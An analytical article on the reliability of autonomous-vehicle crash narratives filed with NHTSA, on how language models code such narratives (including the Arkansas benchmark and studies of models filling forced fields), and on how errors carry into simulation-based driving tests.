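| September 2025 | Fixed object, 6 mph, property damage | The ADS turned into a parking lot entrance and hit a metal chain |
| December 2025 | Fixed object, 17 mph, property damage | Uneven pavement punctured a tire, which touched a curb as the car pulled over |
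| January 2026 | Fixed object, 9 mph, property damage | A teleoperator drove into a construction barricade |

Someone who saw only the fields could easily have judged Tesla too harshly. "Cyclist" suggests that a robotaxi hit a person on a bicycle, and the 8 mph crash that caused an injury looks like a case of the car failing to detect a fence. A careful reader would have noticed the speeds of 0 mph and suspected that other people had run into the Tesla, but the fields do not show how a collision happened.

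The same reader could also have judged the company too leniently. The fields for the two teleoperator crashes don't show that the robotaxi needed help or that the person helping drove it into something. They also don't show when one crash closely resembles another. In May 2026 a Tesla in Dallas turned into a parking lot entrance and hit a thin metal chain, just as one in Austin had done eight months earlier. The fields record both only as collisions with fixed objects, but an engineer who read the narratives would want to know whether the system can detect chains.

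Publishing the narratives made Tesla look less at fault for the crashes, but it also made its cars look more dependent on people. Withholding the narratives had not been a reliable sign that their contents were unfavorable to the company.

### Who was driving?

The structured field "Driver / Operator Type" should have identified the teleoperators. NHTSA's older key includes codes for a person in the vehicle, a remote person, both, and nobody. Tesla first used the remote code for a crash in Houston in May 2026, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). By then it had reported 22 distinct ADS crashes. In all the others, including the fence and barricade crashes, it had left the field blank or listed an operator in the vehicle.

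In the Houston crash, which became public in July, the car had stopped on a dead-end road and needed help to get out. Tesla wrote that the ADS "was being supported remotely" when the car entered a grassy slope, and that the remote operator then hit a hidden tree stump while continuing "to recover the vehicle". The speed was 2 mph and nobody was hurt. In this case the field was plainer than the narrative, which leaves it a little unclear who was steering on the slope.

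Tesla may have started filling in the field more carefully, or its cars may have changed. The two earlier cars had a safety monitor on board, so "in-vehicle" was partly true. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a blog post critical of the company, dates Tesla's first reported crashes without a monitor to May 2026, the month of the Houston crash. The post counts 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes by November, including five with a teleoperator driving. Tesla had not marked a remote operator in two of those five, presumably the fence and barricade crashes.

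The remote code is also too broad, because NHTSA's older definition covers anyone outside the vehicle who is *capable* of driving it, taking over in an emergency or giving assistance. An employee who only suggests a route to the software would get the same code as one who steers the vehicle.

Motorhead also objects that Tesla reported its automation as "verified engaged" in all five crashes, even though a person was driving. These reports may well be correct under NHTSA's 30-second window. If the ADS stops, and a teleoperator takes over and hits a fence 20 seconds later, the right answer is still "engaged". An analyst who reads that word as "the software was driving at impact" would be mistaken. Analysts need the narrative to tell whether the software or a person was driving at impact, and it was unavailable until May 2026.

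Even when the narrative text is available, it can leave questions unanswered. In a June 2026 crash in Austin, Tesla wrote that its car "came to a stop" behind an SUV, which then reversed into it, but the company listed the Tesla's movement before the crash as "Backing". The car may have stopped and then backed up to get out of the way, as Electrek speculates, or someone may have entered the SUV's movement by mistake. Only the first explanation would suggest that the Tesla responded to the SUV.

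### Why the reason for an omission matters

The same information can be missing from crash data because a company lied, claimed confidentiality, didn't have the information or habitually writes vague reports. These causes can also combine. In Cruise's ten-day report, the paralegal didn't know about the dragging, colleagues who did know thought a narrative should stop at the collision, and the company later admitted that it intended to influence the investigation. A reader of the report could not have told these causes apart, but they need quite different remedies.

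NHTSA needs penalties and evidence other than the company's written account to counter deliberately false reports. It had both in the Cruise case, but only because an employee had asked for the video. The agency could routinely request video whenever a person is hurt. Its objection that verification would delay the first report doesn't apply to a video that arrives a week later, although staff would need time to review it.

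Penalties don't work against a company that withholds text through the proper procedure. NHTSA should instead rule on confidentiality claims quickly, or reject any that cover a whole narrative. Until then, researchers should treat the withheld text as unknown. Tesla at least withheld everything, so nobody could mistake a flattering selection for the full record. A company that claimed confidentiality only for its most embarrassing crashes would distort the statistics more, even though its public file would look more open.

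Some companies don't yet have the facts when they report a crash. In a September 2026 report, Tesla wrote that its car had driven over a pothole in Dallas at about 29 mph and that one customer "alleged they sought medical care". The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* (2026) lists the outcome as a minor injury with hospitalization, which sounds much more certain. Tesla may have known no more than it wrote, in which case "alleged" was the honest word. A later update could add what was missing, but NHTSA expects updates to only about 4% of five-day ADS reports, compared with 9% for Level 2, because ADS vehicles record enough data to make the first report detailed. That explanation is good for speeds and positions but weak for injuries, since a car's sensors can't record what a doctor finds two days later and companies have no duty to ask.

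Companies' habitual vague wording is the hardest of these to regulate. Phrases like "made contact with" and "supported remotely" aren't false and don't need updating. NHTSA addressed the problem only at Cruise, which it required to plan for "objective reporting" that presents the facts in a way that describes "the role or performance of the ADS". The instructions in NHTSA's amended order, issued seven months later, don't extend this duty to other companies.

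More specific questions on the form would probably work better than a general call for objectivity. NHTSA could ask who was steering at impact and how hard the vehicle had braked. In 2026 it rejected requests for other details, such as signal timing, because of the burden on companies, but an operator with a full recording could answer these two questions in a few minutes. NHTSA could also ask whether the vehicle moved again after its first stop. Cruise's paralegal would have had to find that out to complete the form.

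## What is lost when a language model reads a crash narrative?

Zhang and Chen (2025) report in *Improving Crash Data Quality with Large Language Models* that a person needs about three minutes to check a crash narrative against the boxes on the form. Kentucky has around 150,000 crashes a year, so checking them all would take about 7,500 hours. In their tests, a large language model needed about five seconds per narrative to answer a single question.

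In the studies so far, language models seldom miss a fact that the narrative states plainly. Most of the loss happens earlier, when the person writing the narrative leaves something out. But the writer's wording can also influence a model's answer, and a badly designed list of codes can lead the model to give an answer that the narrative doesn't support.

### From sentences to codes

The analyst gives the model a narrative, a list of fields and the permitted codes for each field, and the model returns one code per field. For lighting, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) allowed daylight, dark with street lights, dark without street lights, dawn or dusk, and "unknown". Jang told the model that "unknown" was a correct answer when the narrative didn't give the information, and not to guess. For example, if a narrative didn't mention injuries, the model was not to assume that nobody was hurt.

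A careful model reading Waymo's account of the Los Angeles driveway crash should code the lighting as "daylight", because the crash happened shortly after noon, and the speed limit as "unknown". It should also code the Waymo as the vehicle that was struck. If Waymo had described the contact wrongly, that last code would be incorrect even though it matched the account.

A test of extraction can therefore measure either fidelity to the text, if the answer key comes from people who read the same narrative, or agreement with another account of the crash, if the key comes from the official record. The official record may contain facts that the narrative lacks, or errors of its own. The two scores can differ widely. In *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, Rafe and Das (2026) used a model to look for drug involvement in Texas narratives, and it scored 0.96 out of 1 against human readers but only 0.48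 against the official codes.

### The Arkansas benchmark

The broadest recent test scored language models against the official record. Bharati, Khatri and Bharati (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding*, paired police narratives of fatal crashes in Arkansas with entries in the state's crash database. Matching by date, road name and time of day yielded 4,194 crashes from 2015 to 2025.

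The narratives averaged 35 words. An invented one of that length might read: "Vehicle 1 was traveling north on Highway 67 when it crossed the center line and struck Vehicle 2 head-on. The driver of Vehicle 1 died at the scene. An ambulance took the other driver away."

Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used crash narratives to code six fields: how the vehicles collided, whether a pedestrian or cyclist was involved, the type of intersection, whether the crash was related to a work zone, the road surface and the lighting. The models could return 999 for "unknown". The best model, GPT-5.5 (High), matched the official code for 38.5% of the values. Always giving the most common code, without using the narratives, would have matched 76.5%.

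The model returned a specific code that differed from the official one for only 4.9% of the values. For most of the rest it returned 999, meaning "unknown", while the official database had "unknown" for just 50 of 25,164 values. Bharati and colleagues counted each 999 as a disagreement whenever the database had a specific code.

Coverage, the share of values for which a model gave a specific code, ranged from 25% to 43%. Those codes matched the official ones 88% to 95% of the time.

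Agreement with the official codes varied more between fields than between models. Five of the six models matched the code for pedestrians and cyclists in at least 92% of crashes. For the manner of collision, the range was 53% to 79%. For road surface and light, no model matched the code in much more than 1% of crashes, and all six returned 999 for the light in 99.5% of crashes. Bharati and colleagues suspect that officers record the light in its box and don't repeat it in the text, but didn't check the narratives for this. The invented example above doesn't mention light or road surface, so even a better model could not recover them from it.

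Some of the variation came from the instructions, which told the models to code only what the text "explicitly stated or strongly supported". It is unclear whether an officer's not mentioning a work zone strongly supports "no work zone". The three Claude models nearly always returned 999 for this field, while the other three gave a code somewhat more often. Across all fields, Claude Fable 5 coded only 29% of values, but 94.5% of its codes matched. GPT-5.5 (High) coded 43%, and 88.7% matched. These figures don't show which model reads better, because each model in effect chose which values to code.

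The setup may also have lowered the scores. Bharati and colleagues uploaded roughly 500 narratives at a time, a year's worth, through the companies' chat websites, and ran each model once.

### Why two measures rank the systems differently

As in the Indiana comparison, raw agreement flatters anyone who always gives the commonest answer. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement one would expect by chance:

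κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement that would result if the program gave out its codes in the same proportions but at random. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. Bharati and colleagues' averages over the six fields show how much the choice of measure matters:

| System | Raw agreement | Kappa | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
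| Always the commonest code | 76.5% | 0.00 | 100% |
| Keyword rules | 57.1% | 0.26 | 67% |
| GPT-5.5 (High) | 38.5% | 0.28 | 43% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 28.0% | 0.24 | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.7% | 0.10 | 25% |
| Always "unknown" | 0.2% | 0.00 | 0% |

Work zones show why the top row has a kappa of zero. In Arkansas, 97.9% of the crashes did not involve a work zone, so a program that always answers "no" is right 97.9% of the time. Its expected agreement by chance is also 97.9%, so the numerator of kappa is zero. The program also misses all of the roughly 88 work-zone crashes.

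Kappa is also flawed, because it penalizes abstention. Suppose that 90 of 100 crashes happened on dry roads and 10 on wet ones. A model correctly codes 40 of the dry crashes and 8 of the wet ones, and returns "unknown" for the other 52. Its raw agreement is 48%. The chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.08, or 36.8%, so kappa is only 0.18, even though the model found most of the wet-road crashes and never gave a wrong code. Comparisons of models that can abstain should therefore report coverage and the accuracy of the codes given, alongside kappa.

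The keyword rules achieve almost the same kappa as GPT-5.5 (High). They search for words such as "head-on" or "construction" and otherwise assign a default, such as "no work zone". Bharati and colleagues conclude that their results don't support any claim that language models add value over conventional text processing for this task.

That is fair for these six fields, but the police had already filled in boxes for all six, so an agency has little need to extract them from the text. The better reason to use a language model is to recover facts the form has no box for, such as who moved first, and the Arkansas benchmark didn't test that.

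### When the model and the record disagree

If a model's code differs from the official one, the model may have misread the text. It is also possible that:

- the official coder used another part of the crash report;
- the researchers paired the narrative with the wrong crash;
- the text doesn't settle the question;
- the official code is wrong.

Bharati and colleagues could not tell these apart because nobody independently reviewed the disagreements. For instance, GPT-5.5 (High) coded as front-to-front 119 crashes that the database lists as angle crashes (18% of all angle crashes). That would be a serious error in a simulation, since the cars would approach each other from the wrong directions. But if an officer wrote only that one car "struck" another, the model had little information about the type of crash.

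Official codes can be wrong on a large scale. Kentucky's form has a box for secondary crashes, which result from an earlier crash, such as when a driver runs into the traffic stopped behind it. Zhang and Chen cite a statewide analysis which found that only 8% to 13% of the crashes officers marked as secondary in 2015–2017 really were. Many officers had apparently taken the term to mean a second impact within the same crash. If a model had classified those crashes correctly from their narratives, its labels would have differed from most of the marked boxes.

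Agreement between a model's output and the official codes is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks. The same officer may write the narrative and enter the codes, so a driver's lie can end up in both, and a model that extracts the lie from the text will match the code.

Longer accounts by specialists give a model more information. *Domain-Adapted Pre-trained Language Models for Implicit Information Extraction in Crash Narratives* (Wang, Kovaceva and colleagues, 2025) used summaries from NHTSA's in-depth crash investigations. GPT-4o, a much older model than those in the Arkansas test, matched the investigators' code for the manner of collision in 90.9% of cases. The categories differ from those in the Arkansas test, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the quality of the text can matter more than the quality of the model. Length alone doesn't explain the result, since agreement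 in the Arkansas data was slightly lower for longer narratives, perhaps because officers write more about complicated crashes.

GPT-4o did much worse when it had to choose a detailed crash type for each vehicle from nearly 100 codes. It chose the matching code 45% to 70% of the time, depending on how many vehicles were involved. Wang and colleagues then trained smaller models on about 3,000 coded examples, and the best reached roughly 77% for two-vehicle crashes. These crashes were the hardest for the trained models because the narrative switches between two vehicles doing different things. If a model mixes them up, the simulation assigns one driver's mistake to the other.

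### Reading the operators' narratives

Jang's study deals most directly with robotaxis. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 coded the narratives of 2,653 ADS crashes from the SGO files without access to the structured fields that the companies had filled in. Jang then compared the results with those fields.

| Field | Accuracy | Share of crashes scored |
|---|---|---|
| On a public road | 99.6% | 98% |
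| Injury severity | 97.9% | 24% |
| Vehicle towed because of damage | 95.6% | 25% |
| Air bag deployed | 95.3% | 40% |
| ADS engaged at impact | 93.3% | 98% |
| Which vehicle struck the other | 86.7% | 61% |
| Lighting | 85.6% | 40% |
| ADS vehicle's movement before the crash | 83.0% | 97% |
| Crash type | 74.4% | 64% |

A program that always answered "yes" would have at least matched the language model's score for public roads, because Jang had already used the structured fields to remove crashes in parking lots.

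The model may have been right about engagement in the cases counted as errors. Jang kept only crashes that the company reported as "verified engaged", but the model coded 174 of them as not engaged at impact, which accounts for the whole 6.7% shortfall. Both can be right, because the companies reported engagement within NHTSA's 30-second window, whereas Jang asked about the moment of impact. Jang evidently accepted the model's coding of these crashes, because the comparison of ADS and human crashes leaves them out.

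Crash type was the hardest field because the model has to work it out from where the vehicles were heading and which parts touched, whereas an author usually writes down that an air bag deployed. The model found all 59 crashes that the structured fields identified as single-vehicle, but also put about 11 others in that category. Jang could not check crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, because the contact areas don't show which way the vehicles were heading.

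### Who hit whom

The most worrying result is for the striking vehicle, even though the model scored 86.7% on this field. Other vehicles hit robotaxis far more often than the reverse, so a model can score well by nearly always coding the robotaxi as "struck". According to the contact areas, the robotaxi was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model recognized only 7 of them. If Jang had relied on the model, the share of crashes with the robotaxi as the striking vehicle would have been 4.1% instead of 10.7%.

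Jang's explanation is that the model picked up the operators' framing, even though the prompt told it to go by the contact geometry and never by fault. This might happen if an operator writes, for example, "A sedan abruptly changed lanes ahead of the AV, and the sedan's rear bumper made contact with the AV's front bumper." The front of the robotaxi hit the back of the sedan, but the subject of each verb is the sedan or its bumper.

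The prompt may have contributed, because it defined the robotaxi as "struck" if the other vehicle made contact with it while it was stationary or "lawfully-proceeding", and "lawfully" is hard to apply without thinking about fault. The sample is also small. With 7 out of 26, the true recognition rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 46%. Even 46% would be far too low for a study of how often robotaxis run into things.

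The errors mostly favor the operator, so adding more narratives would not cancel them out. Jang used the contact areas for the main analysis instead. The operator fills those in too, but a code for "front" is much harder to slant than a sentence.

### What happens when one sentence changes

Jang also asked the model to judge, with "yes", "maybe" or "no", whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. To test these judgments, Jang made twelve kinds of edit, each with a known correct effect, to 50 narratives.

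Adding a relevant fact, such as an injury, a police officer at the scene or a deployed air bag, raised the label in 94% to 100% of cases. Irrelevant edits should not have changed the label, but it stayed the same in only 82% of cases. The prompt had told the model to ignore which company ran the vehicle and the fact that the company had reported the crash to NHTSA, and not to treat sensor damage alone as evidence. But renaming the operator changed the label in 14% of cases, boilerplate about the NHTSA filing changed it in 15%, and sensor damage alone changed it in 31%.

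Part of this may be random variation, since Jang doesn't report how often the label changes when the model reads the same narrative twice. If the effect is real, it could bias comparisons between companies, because an operator whose lawyers add the same paragraph to every report would tend to have its labels shifted in the same direction.

The operators' omissions affected these labels more than the model's mistakes did. In 512 crashes, the operator had named a police agency in a structured field, which suggests that the police knew about the crash. The model labeled 240 of these "no", and 237 of those narratives never mentioned the police. Of the 112 crashes in which an air bag deployed, the model labeled 20 "no", and all 20 narratives left out the air bag. For injuries, the model labeled 20 crashes "no", and 18 of those narratives didn't mention injuries. Less than 1% of the time, the model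 overlooked a fact that was in the text.

The design of the reportability label made the omissions worse. The label has no "unknown" code, and the prompt told the model to start from "no" and move up only on positive evidence. That rule is reasonable for minor scrapes, but it also means that when a narrative doesn't mention the police, the model records that nobody would have called them.

### Why a guess is worse than a blank

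Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested directly what happens when a form has no room for "unknown". The test used social media posts and customer support tickets instead of crash reports. Each post came with the number of likes and replies but none of the replies themselves, so nobody could have known what people thought of it. Usman asked GPT-5.5 about the reaction in three formats:

- In free text, it made up an answer in 2% of trials.
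- On a form that offered "insufficient evidence", it never did.
- On a form that required an answer, it did so in all 40 trials.

Fields with a fixed list of codes, which largely make up crash forms, were the most dangerous. For support calls with no transcript, GPT-5.5 still picked a mood for the customer in all 20 trials. When the form also required a quotation, the model wrote that none was available, because a text field allows that answer.

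Offering "unknown" doesn't always solve the problem. Nine smaller models that anyone can download still made up answers in 60% to 100% of trials. Agencies have good reason to prefer such models, because officers often include names and license numbers in narratives, and a downloaded model can run without sending those details to another company. Usman also tried telling models not to infer the reaction, but this made no difference for four of six models on the form that required an answer.

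These rates don't apply to crash reports. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented the crowd's reaction in 90% of trials but never invented a customer's words. An analyst should test the chosen model on crash narratives, for instance by deleting the sentence about the weather and checking whether the model still returns a weather code.

For someone building a simulation, a made-up code is worse than a blank. If a narrative doesn't mention the road surface and the form requires "dry", "wet", "snow" or "ice", "dry" is the obvious guess, and in Arkansas it would be right about 84% of the time. But if the road was wet, the simulated cars will stop in much too short a distance. With typical tire grip (0.7 on a dry road and 0.4 on a wet one), a car braking from 40 mph needs about 76 feet to stop on the dry road and 134 feet on the wet one. A driving system could therefore pass the simulated test even though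 it would have crashed on the real road.

If a report omits the road surface and the model returns "unknown", the test builder can look up the weather or run the scenario on both wet and dry roads. A guess gives the builder no reason to do either. It can also hide missing data from automated checks. *TRACE* (Salsabil and Elbaum, 2026) describes a program that discards crash reports without a location, a road layout or a general direction of travel for the vehicles, and then has a language model estimate where each vehicle started. A report with a made-up direction would pass that check. *TRACER* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that several sequences of motion can fit the same report. A forced answer gives one of them with no sign that the others were possible.

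Guesses also tend toward common values. If a model fills every gap with "dry" and "no work zone", a scenario benchmark built from its codes will have too few wet roads and work zones, and the builder can't tell which "dry" codes were guesses.

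## How does an error in a report become an error in a simulated test?

Software that turns crash reports into simulations has to fill in the speeds and positions the reports leave out, and someone watching the finished simulation can't tell which numbers came from the report.

Most tools follow roughly the same steps:

1. Extract facts from the report.
2. Choose or build a road.
3. Place the vehicles on it.
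4. Give each vehicle a speed and a path.
5. Run the simulation and see whether the vehicles collide.
6. Let the driving system under test take over one of the vehicles.

### Where the numbers come from

Facts can disappear in the first step even if a language model reads the report perfectly. The tool in *SoVAR* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2024) extracts ten facts, such as the weather, the number of lanes and what each driver did. The list includes the speed limit but not how fast anyone was driving. It also leaves out slopes and parked vans, so the rare police report that mentions a blocked view would produce the same simulation as one that doesn't.

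*An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (Safa, Jiang and Zheng, 2026) presents a pipeline that generates programs in Scenic, a language for describing traffic scenes in which some values vary at random. The pipeline sorts the time of a crash into "daytime" or "nighttime", which the simulator runs as noon or 10 p.m. If a low sun blinded a driver, the simulation will therefore put the sun overhead.

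Reports usually give the type of road and sometimes the number of lanes, but few tools look up the actual street. Safa and colleagues use the towns that come with CARLA, a free driving simulator, so every intersection crash takes place in the same town. SoVAR uses a map of San Francisco and accepts any road of the right type with enough lanes. *Txt2Sce*, by Ji, Feng and colleagues (2025), starts from the narratives that operators file in California and picks at random among the roads that fit. *CrashAgent*, by Li, Ding and colleagues (2025), creates a new road from the crash diagram, using a model that reads text and images. It got the lane counts right for about half of 100 crashes. The TRACE benchmark is an exception, since Salsabil and Elbaum take their roads from OpenStreetMap, a public map.

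Placing the vehicles involves more guesswork. Txt2Sce sorts each vehicle into one of seven positions relative to the autonomous vehicle, then puts it in the leftmost lane unless its next maneuver requires a different one. If a report doesn't give the vehicles' directions, Safa and colleagues' pipeline makes them drive in opposite directions, which the researchers call the "highest risk configuration". Two cars that may have been going the same way could then meet head-on in the simulation.

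SAFE, a tool that Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *From Accidents to Insights*, has a language model estimate the paths from the text, the sketch and a store of example trajectories. (The first version of the paper called the tool TRACE, but it has nothing to do with Salsabil and Elbaum's benchmark.)

Speed is the biggest gap because reports often omit it. When a car's speed is missing, Txt2Sce uses 6 meters per second (13 mph), and Safa and colleagues use 10 meters per second (22 mph). The faster car needs almost three times the distance to brake, so the same report can produce quite different tests. In Guo and colleagues' worked example, each vehicle keeps a constant speed no higher than the speed limit. Under that rule, the driver in the Katy crash, who was going more than 70 mph on a 30 mph street, would go at most 30 mph in the simulation.

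The vehicles may miss each other in the simulation. In one of Luo and colleagues' cases, one car drove straight through an intersection and the other turned, as the report described, but they got there at different times. Some tools prevent this by adjusting the numbers. SoVAR uses a constraint solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of equations. One equation requires both vehicles to reach the collision point at the same moment. CrashAgent uses a genetic algorithm, which tries many combinations of numbers, keeps the best ones and varies them. One criterion is that the colliding vehicles come close enough together. With the module that includes this search, 92% of the simulations contained a collision, compared with 8% when a model wrote the script directly.

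In the last step, the driving system under test takes control of one vehicle. In SoVAR, the other vehicles keep following their computed paths, so they won't brake if the test vehicle pulls out, though a human driver might. SoVAR and SAFE both give each vehicle a turn as the test vehicle. The original driver's actions then matter less, although the tool may have used them to work out where and when the vehicles would meet. Errors about the other vehicles remain in the test.

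### A left turn with the wrong speed

Suppose a robotaxi needs 3.0 seconds to clear a left turn, and starts turning when an oncoming car is 60 meters away. The speed limit is 40 mph, but the oncoming car is doing 50. It reaches the robotaxi after 2.7 seconds and they collide. The car's driver tells a police officer that he was doing 40, and the officer writes that down.

At 40 mph the car takes 3.4 seconds to cover 60 meters, so a simulation with the reported speed and the true distance shows a near miss. Something in the account must therefore be wrong, because the car would have to travel at least 45 mph to cover 60 meters within 3 seconds.

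A tool that requires a collision will get rid of this evidence. Reports seldom give the distance between vehicles, so the tool is free to choose it, and it can produce a crash at 40 mph by starting the oncoming car about 54 meters away:

| Version | Speed of oncoming car | Starting distance | Arrives after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real crash | 50 mph | 60 m | 2.7 s | Collision |
| Reported speed, true distance | 40 mph | 60 m | 3.4 s | Near miss |
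| Reported speed, adjusted distance | 40 mph | 54 m | 3.0 s | Collision |

The last version agrees with the report and ends in the right kind of crash, but an invented distance now hides the speed error. It is also an easier test than the real crash. A driving system that clears the turn in 2.8 seconds would pass with 0.2 seconds to spare, but on the real road the oncoming car would have hit it. The test also no longer shows whether the system notices that an oncoming car is speeding. If there is a collision, the simulation will understate its severity, since a car at 50 mph has 56% more kinetic energy than the same car at 40.

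### What happens to each kind of defect

When a report omits details, SoVAR fills them in with default values. Guo and colleagues justify this by arguing that omitted details "are not crucial to the accident". The Indiana study is strong evidence against that argument, since the police there missed nearly every blocked view that had helped cause a crash.

Txt2Sce is stricter about some gaps and does not build a scenario if the report lacks the vehicles' actions, their relative positions or the order of events. This prevents the worst guesses, but the tool still fills in speed and weather, and all 33 of its starting scenarios were sunny.

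A wrong value in a report usually gets copied into the simulation. Several tools have the language model check its own output against the report, so a false statement in the report passes. In one of Safa and colleagues' simulations, a car drives into a T-junction without stopping because the narrative said its brakes had failed. The crash came from NHTSA's in-depth files, so investigators had probably looked at the brakes. In an ordinary police report, "brake failure" may be only the driver's excuse, but the simulation would look the same.

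A slanted account can determine which vehicle becomes the hazard. Take the earlier example of a robotaxi that brakes hard for a plastic bag before a van hits it from behind. If the operator writes that the van driver "failed to keep a safe distance", a tool would naturally simulate a van that follows too closely, and might leave out the bag. The test would then show how a driving system copes with a tailgater. It wouldn't show whether the system slams on the brakes for litter, which is what the operator's engineers would most need to know. (Txt2Sce wouldn't build this test at all, because it discards rear-end crashes.)

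CrashAgent also uses the language model to decide who was at fault. In one published example, Vehicle 1 was heading west and hit the side of Vehicle 2, which was heading south. The model assigned fault to Vehicle 1, partly on the grounds that a car hit in the side must already have entered the intersection. The same reasoning would clear a driver who ran a red light and was hit in the side. The model's explanation also gave Vehicle 2 priority because it came from the right, "from the south". A car heading south comes from the north, but north was on Vehicle 1's right, so the mistake happened not to change the answer.

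Li and colleagues then test the verdict by changing the blamed driver's behavior until the crash no longer happens. They acknowledge that changing the other driver's behavior can also prevent a crash. In the left-turn example, the cars don't collide if the oncoming car slows to 40 mph or if the robotaxi waits, so the simulation can't show who should have acted differently.

Programs that turn reports into simulated tests resolve inconsistencies by fixed rules. Safa and colleagues tell their model to make the vehicles' types, movements and positions match the sketch, so the sketch can override the text. But the sketch isn't always more reliable. Luo and colleagues found that SAFE had reversed a vehicle's direction of travel, and they blamed a low-resolution sketch. When the model's own readings of a diagram conflict, CrashAgent ranks its reading of the roads above its reading of the lanes,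 and the lanes above the vehicles' positions. A program needs some rule like this to produce a test, but unless it also records the conflict, a tester won't know there was one.

### Matching the report or matching the crash

AC3R, which Gambi, Huynh and Fraser (2019) introduced in *Generating effective test cases for self-driving cars from police reports*, is the oldest of the tools compared here. It extracts facts with older language software and plots the vehicles' paths with fixed rules. One basic limit, according to the instructions for the *AC3R Demo*, is that the default version uses the same car model for every vehicle because the free simulator had only one.

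AC3R's results show how much a success rate depends on the test. Guo and colleagues ran it on roads whose length and width differed from those it was built for, and it reconstructed none of the crashes. Luo and colleagues gave it 19 crashes of the types it supports, and it reproduced 16. The published results for all six tools are similarly hard to compare:

| Tool | Input | How it fills gaps | Result | What counts as success |
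|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC3R (2019) | Report text | Fixed rules for paths | 16 of 19 crashes reproduced, in Luo and colleagues' test | The reported crash occurs |
| SoVAR (2024) | Report text | Defaults, and a solver that makes the vehicles meet | 83% of 150 crashes reconstructed, averaged over three runs | The collision angle matches the report, and no vehicle illegally crosses a line |
| SAFE (2025) | Text and sketch | A model estimates the paths | 15 of 50 crashes reproduced, and 17 of the 19 that AC3R supports | The reported crash occurs |
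| CrashAgent (2025) | Text and diagram | A search for numbers that produce a collision | 92% of 50 simulations contain a collision | Any collision occurs |
| Txt2Sce (2025) | Operators' narratives | Random choice of road, default speeds, sunny weather | 31 of 33 scenarios match | The paper's authors think it matches the report |
| Scenic-based pipeline (2026) | Text and sketch | Default speed and direction, varied within ranges | Over 80% of ratings are "match" for the two best road layouts | Two assessors think it matches the report |

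CrashAgent's 92% is the highest success rate for producing a collision, but it is probably the least informative about accuracy. The tool searches for values that make the vehicles collide, so a collision shows mainly that the search worked. In the same evaluation, the vehicles' relative starting positions were right in just over 60% of cases. A simulation can evidently produce the right outcome even when the road and the cars' positions are wrong.

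SAFE's 15 out of 50 is lower, but SAFE doesn't force the vehicles to meet. Luo and colleagues also ran these simulations with driving software controlling a car. In some of the simulations without a crash, the reconstruction may have been good and the software may have avoided the collision.

Most of the other measures compare the simulation with the report. This is a sensible way to check whether a tool reads reports correctly, but it can't reveal an error in the report itself. In the left-turn example, a simulation that used the false speed of 40 mph would get full marks. If a tool somehow worked out that the true speed was 50 mph, an assessor who had only the report would mark it down.

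Most of the tools also used better reports than a typical police officer would write. SoVAR, SAFE, CrashAgent and the Scenic-based pipeline all used files from NHTSA's special crash studies, which generally describe the vehicles' movements in some detail. Their success rates would probably be lower on narratives like the 35-word ones in Arkansas.

A better check would use crashes with downloaded event data recorder data. Researchers could have the tool build each simulation from only the text and sketch, then compare the simulated speeds and braking with the recorded ones. The main results for these six tools include no such comparison. The check would cover only crashes with a working recorder, but researchers would learn more about realism from even a few dozen of these than from another round of ratings against the report.

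### Does a test have to repeat a real crash?

The developers of these tools have a good reply to much of this: a test can be useful even if it doesn't reproduce the crash accurately. *Automatically Reconstructing Car Crashes from Police Reports for Testing Self-Driving Cars* (2019), a poster on AC3R, describes the tool's purpose as testing critical situations that are hard to test on the road. A car going 40 mph can appear 54 meters away during a left turn. If a robotaxi turns in front of it and gets hit, the robotaxi has a problem, whether or not this exact crash ever happened.

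Developers want such tests. Lou, Deng and colleagues (2022) interviewed people from ten autonomous driving companies and surveyed 100 developers for *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*. The needs they identified included finding unexpected driving situations and building complex scenarios, but reconstructing past crashes accurately was not among the four main ones.

The tools find faults. Ji and colleagues ran 1,832 scenarios on Autoware, an open-source driving system, and recorded 1,788 unexpected behaviors. Most were jerky or unnatural movements, and 179 were collisions. Some of the unexpected behaviors exposed specific defects in the code. For example, if a planned route involved several lane changes, two parts of the software could end up using different routes, and the car never set off. This defect exists regardless of what happened in the crash the test was based on.

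From 200 crash reports, SoVAR produced 25 collisions involving Apollo, Baidu's driving system, compared with 4 when the other vehicles followed random paths. Some of that advantage, perhaps most of it, may come from SoVAR's solver rather than from the crash reports, because the solver aims the vehicles at the same spot at the same time and the random method doesn't. A fairer comparison would aim vehicles at each other in invented situations and test whether the situations from real reports still exposed more faults.

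Some apparent faults also depend on the invented numbers. In one type of collision that Guo and colleagues found, another car crossed a double yellow line and came straight at Apollo. They don't blame Apollo for causing the crash, but argue that a driving system should avoid it if it has enough time to react. That time depends on the starting distance and speed, and SoVAR set both. Developers should check that a competent driver could have avoided such a collision before they treat it as a fault.

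Varying the numbers can make up for an error in the report if the range is wide enough. Txt2Sce varies a speed from half to one and a half times its original value. With the false 40 mph, the range would be 20 to 60 mph, which includes the true 50. If the report gave no speed, Txt2Sce would start from its default, and the range would be only about 7 to 20 mph. Safa and colleagues generate 2,000 versions of each crash but vary their default speed only between about 18 and 27 mph, so none of those versions would include a car going 50.

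The reply doesn't work for estimates of real-world risk. Ji and colleagues report that 73.7% of Autoware's collisions happened in rain or fog, and take this as a sign that it handles such conditions badly. They may be right, but the percentage also depends on how many rainy and foggy versions the program generated from scenarios that had all started out sunny. The percentage therefore can't show how much more often Autoware would crash in the rain on a real street. To estimate that, the tests would need realistic proportions of rain, speeds and traffic, which crash reports with their gaps filled by defaults don't supply.

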